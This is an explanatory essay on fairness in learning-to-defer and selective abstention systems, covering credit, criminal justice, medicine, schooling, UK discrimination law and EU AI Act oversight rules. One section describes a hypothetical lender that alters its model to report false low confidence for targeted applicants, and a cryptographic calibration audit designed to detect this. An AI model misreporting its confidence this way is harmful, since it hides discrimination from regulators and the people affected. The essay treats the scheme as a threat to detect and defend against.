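Ordinary selective classification and learning to defer differ most when the model and the decision-maker both make many errors on the same cases. Madras and colleagues give the example of melanomas without pigment. Suppose the model is wrong about 30% of them and doctors are wrong about 40%. An ordinary selective classifier with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would pass them to doctors, but a model that has learned to defer would classify them itself.

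To reduce disparities, Madras and colleagues add a penalty equal to the average of the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates. They calculate it on the final decisions, whether the model or a human makes them. If a judge wrongly flags many Black defendants, the model can lower the penalty by deciding more of those cases itself.

The experiments used the COMPAS data about reoffending and the Heritage Health data, where the model predicts whether patients have other serious illnesses. Real decisions were hard to obtain, so separate neural networks were trained to act as decision-makers, using information the model lacked.

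| Simulated decision-maker | How the team created it | What the deferring model did |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate but indifferent to fairness | Ordinary training with the extra information | Achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and error gaps than fixed-cost abstention |
| Highly biased | Training that rewarded larger gaps between groups | Deferred less often, and at different rates for the two groups |
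| Inconsistent | Reversing 30% of its answers about younger defendants or male patients | Deferred less on those people and more on everyone else |

On COMPAS, the accurate decision-maker was wrong 24% of the time and the model 29%. If the decision-maker's error rate for younger defendants was also 24%, reversing 30% of its answers about them would raise that rate to about 40%, so passing their cases from the model to the decision-maker would usually make the outcome worse. The best combinations of the model and the inconsistent decision-maker were more accurate than either alone. The most accurate combinations also had the highest accuracy for their worst-served subgroup.

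The simulated conditions favored the method. On COMPAS, the simulated judge's extra information was whether the defendant went on to reoffend violently, so it had the right answer in some cases. The simulated judge also behaved the same way in training and testing, while real judges may behave differently once a model starts choosing their cases. When a model withholds cases from an unreliable reviewer, some people get no human review because the reviewer is bad at judging people like them. Improving the reviewer might serve them better.

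### Later work on fair deferral

Charusaie and Samadi (2024) point out in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* that a fair model and a fair reviewer can still be unfair when combined. In an invented example, each group has 100 creditworthy applicants, half of them salaried and half self-employed. The table shows how many the model and the reviewer would each approve if they decided alone.

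| Creditworthy applicants | Model approves | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, salaried | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Group A, self-employed | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Group B, salaried | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Group B, self-employed | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

The model and the reviewer it defers to would each approve 80% of group A and 80% of group B if they decided every case alone. But if the model decides the salaried applicants and defers on the self-employed, together they approve everyone in group A and 60% of group B.

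Charusaie and Samadi therefore work out the model's predictions and its deferrals together. For demographic parity in the final decisions, the best rule gives each option a score and picks the highest:

- refuse: 1 − p
- approve: p − t
- defer: P( reviewer is right ) − t × P( reviewer approves )

Here p is the probability that the applicant will repay, and t is a penalty on approvals that differs between groups. The penalty is positive in the group that would otherwise get too many approvals and negative in the other. Suppose p is 0.60, and the reviewer has a 62% chance of being right and a 40% chance of approving. Without the parity constraint, the model defers because 0.62 is higher than 0.60. If t is −0.1, approving scores 0.70 and deferring scores 0.66, so the model approves the applicant instead of deferring to a reviewer who would probably refuse.

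For COMPAS, they had real people's predictions about 1,000 defendants. Their method could achieve smaller gaps between groups in positive predictions than Madras and colleagues' penalty, though it wasn't necessarily more accurate when the gap didn't matter. On census income data, they simulated an expert who was right about 85% of white people and 60% of others, and the method stayed within its equalised odds limits on the test data. They also prove that a rule learned from labels that record only "defer" or "decide" can do badly on new cases. Yin and colleagues' networks learn from similar labels, which may be one reason the networks lost most of their gain on new people.

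Other researchers have studied teams of reviewers. Suppose 80% of reviewers can only guess about group A, the other 20% can only guess about group B, and all of them are otherwise always right. A randomly chosen reviewer is then right about 60% of group A and 90% of group B. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) shows that if the system learns whom to trust from these reviewers' own answers, the expected gap between the groups stays the same. To narrow it, the system needs some initial information about which reviewers are reliable for which group. *FiFAR* (2023) provides a fraud dataset for testing such systems, in which some of the simulated reviewers are more likely to wrongly reject older customers.

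Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, wanted a method that works without knowing each patient's group. They train a separate classifier for each group, then another network that uses the image to select which classifiers to use and whether to consult a clinician. The system can also combine the clinician's answer with the classifiers' instead of handing over the case entirely. They measured accuracy with a score that falls when groups differ, averaged over coverage levels. On four collections of medical images, the system scored 1.1 to 3.6 points higher than their version of Madras and colleagues' method.

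Zhang and colleagues also simulated the clinicians, and made their mistakes random. On three of the four collections, the simulated clinicians were equally accurate for both groups. Real clinicians probably make mistakes on many of the same images as the software, so combining their answers with the software's may help less than it did in the simulation.

Deferral methods don't account for fairness unless someone designs them to. For example, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) presents a method with no fairness constraints, and warns that the pattern of deferrals in a loan system could reveal applicants' demographic information.

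### Delay and scrutiny as costs in themselves

Unequal coverage can do harm even if reviewers never make a mistake. In the first example, people in group B are four times as likely as people in group A to go to review. If review takes two weeks, the average delay is 1.4 days in group A and 5.6 days in group B. For the British patients whose X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report, being sent to a radiologist instead of getting an automatic result could mean a much longer delay. If the model abstains and nobody is available to review the case, the person gets no service.

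The same delay can harm some people more than others. Canetti and colleagues note that waiting for a loan may be hardest on poorer applicants, including those very likely to repay. Other abstentions can lead to invasive medical tests or stigma from a longer investigation.

In schools, abstention might bring a student extra help. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (*Knowing When to Defer*, 2025) studied three models that predict whether a student will answer the next maths question correctly. They proposed passing the least certain 20% of predictions to a teacher. Without those predictions, accuracy rose from about 72% by 2.3 to 3.0 points, depending on the model.

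| Students | Share of predictions passed to a teacher |
|---|---|
| Female, male or unspecified gender | 19–22% |
| Years 5 to 8 | 15–18% |
| Years 9 to 11 | 22–29% |
| Weakest quarter of students | 16–17% |

The models abstained about equally often for each gender, but more often for older students. Mitton and colleagues think this is because older students get harder questions, and they don't consider the difference unfair. They didn't test that explanation, and another of their results counts against it. A question's difficulty explained at most 1.5% of the variation in the uncertainty that comes from the models' limited knowledge, though they measured difficulty by how often students answered correctly, which may hide differences between year groups. Separate thresholds for each year group would equalise coverage, but they usually wouldn't equalise error as well.

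Mitton and colleagues also see it as fair that the weakest students had the lowest abstention rate, because the models weren't sending those students to teachers by default. But if a teacher's attention helps, those students get the least of it. If abstention just means an extra quiz, they may be better off. Nobody knows which description is more accurate, because Mitton and colleagues haven't tried the system in a classroom.

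### Withholding a prediction or showing it with a warning

In many organisations, a person makes every decision and the model only gives advice. *Unequal Uncertainty*, a legal analysis first posted in August 2025, compares two ways of handling an uncertain prediction in that setting. With selective abstention, the system withholds the prediction and the person decides without it. With selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag. Both apply when the prediction's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 0.9 bits, for example, they would apply when the model gives an applicant between a 32% and a 68% chance of repaying.

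The paper contains no experiments. It works through hypothetical cases in consumer credit and criminal sentencing, and concludes that friction is legally safer but may or may not lead to better decisions.

One objection to abstention is that it creates two tracks, in which some applicants get quick, consistent decisions with the model's help, while others wait longer and depend more on which loan officer reads their file. If the lender has poorer data about some ethnic groups, members of those groups are more likely to end up on the slower track. Abstention also discards information, since even an uncertain prediction can improve a close decision.

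Friction puts everyone through the same process, but a flag, like the explanations IFAC gives reviewers, helps only if people know how to use it. If the model predicts with low confidence that an applicant will repay, a lender who sees the flag may refuse a loan that the applicant would have received from the model alone. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour people who already have an advantage. It also doubts the value of the written warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court required on COMPAS reports in *State v. Loomis* (2016), because judges have limited ability to evaluate the tool and tend to anchor on its score.

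The discrimination argument concerns the UK's Equality Act 2010. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and it is almost never justifiable. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that an entropy threshold probably doesn't qualify, because entropy depends on many things besides a person's group. A claim of indirect discrimination is more plausible. It has three steps:

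1. The claimant identifies a rule that applies to everyone. The abstention threshold is one.
2. The claimant shows that it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, such as more frequent diversion to a slower and less consistent process.
3. The organisation can defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as making fewer mistakes.

Abstention is most vulnerable at the third step. A lender would need evidence that unaided staff make fewer mistakes on uncertain cases, and that less discriminatory alternatives wouldn't work. As alternatives, the paper suggests friction, recalibrating the model or setting a separate threshold for each group. The last is risky because it could itself amount to direct discrimination.

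A lender could also dispute the second step by arguing, as Schreuder and Chzhen do, that lower coverage can help a disadvantaged group. Evidence about waiting times and refusals would then matter more than the abstention rate.

Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The claimant didn't have to prove that the software was biased.

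Data protection law gives companies another reason to involve people. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK organisations can fully automate most decisions if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. The safeguards don't apply if there is "meaningful human involvement", so a company can avoid them by adding a reviewer, who may introduce bias or approve whatever the model predicts. *Unequal Uncertainty* recommends recording how uncertain the model was, whether the reviewer agreed with its prediction, and why.

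### Pretending to be uncertain

An institution could also abuse abstention deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. It alters its model to report low confidence for those people, then puts them through a review so slow and demanding that many give up. Regulators see few refusals, and checking the model's accuracy doesn't reveal the manipulation because the underlying predictions remain correct. In tests on five datasets, the manipulation changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

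It does affect calibration, since a model that reports 60% confidence but is right 95% of the time is clearly more certain than it admits. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that looks for this:

1. The auditor supplies a set of cases with known labels.
2. The lender commits to one version of its model and runs it on those cases.
3. A program calculates the calibration error in each range of confidence.
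4. The auditor learns only whether the error in every range is below a limit set in advance.

A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, lets the lender show that it did the calculation correctly without revealing its model. The manipulation at least doubled the average calibration error on all five datasets.

The audit works only if the auditor's cases include enough of the targeted people. Failing it doesn't prove dishonesty, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. The audit can also be slow. The proof took less than a second per case for small models that use tables of personal data, but the estimated time for a model that guesses age from photographs was more than five minutes per case. At that rate, an audit with 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

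Pooling all groups can also hide the problem. Suppose the model reports 60% confidence for 120 people. It really is uncertain about 100 of them, and gets 60 of those right. The other 20 are targeted people, and it gets 19 of them right. Its overall accuracy is then 79 out of 120, or 66%, only six points above its reported confidence. Checking the targeted group separately would show a gap of 35 points.

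Even a perfect audit of this kind covers only the confidence scores. A lender that never collects good data about a group could pass, because its model's uncertainty about that group's members is real. Another might pass with a well-calibrated model but set a very high confidence threshold or make its review process miserable for applicants. To catch these problems, regulators would need each group's coverage, waiting times and final outcomes.

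### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. INNOQ's *Article 14* summarises the overseers' role as monitoring and understanding the system, intervening and overriding it. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

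These duties don't apply yet. Many were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A separate duty to support AI literacy among staff already applies, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

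Passing uncertain cases to a person probably isn't enough to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, because a reviewer who sees only those cases can't catch the model's confident mistakes. The article also doesn't set a minimum coverage or require equal coverage across groups. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context cause over-reliance. Deployers control much of that context, including how many cases each reviewer handles and how long they have for each.
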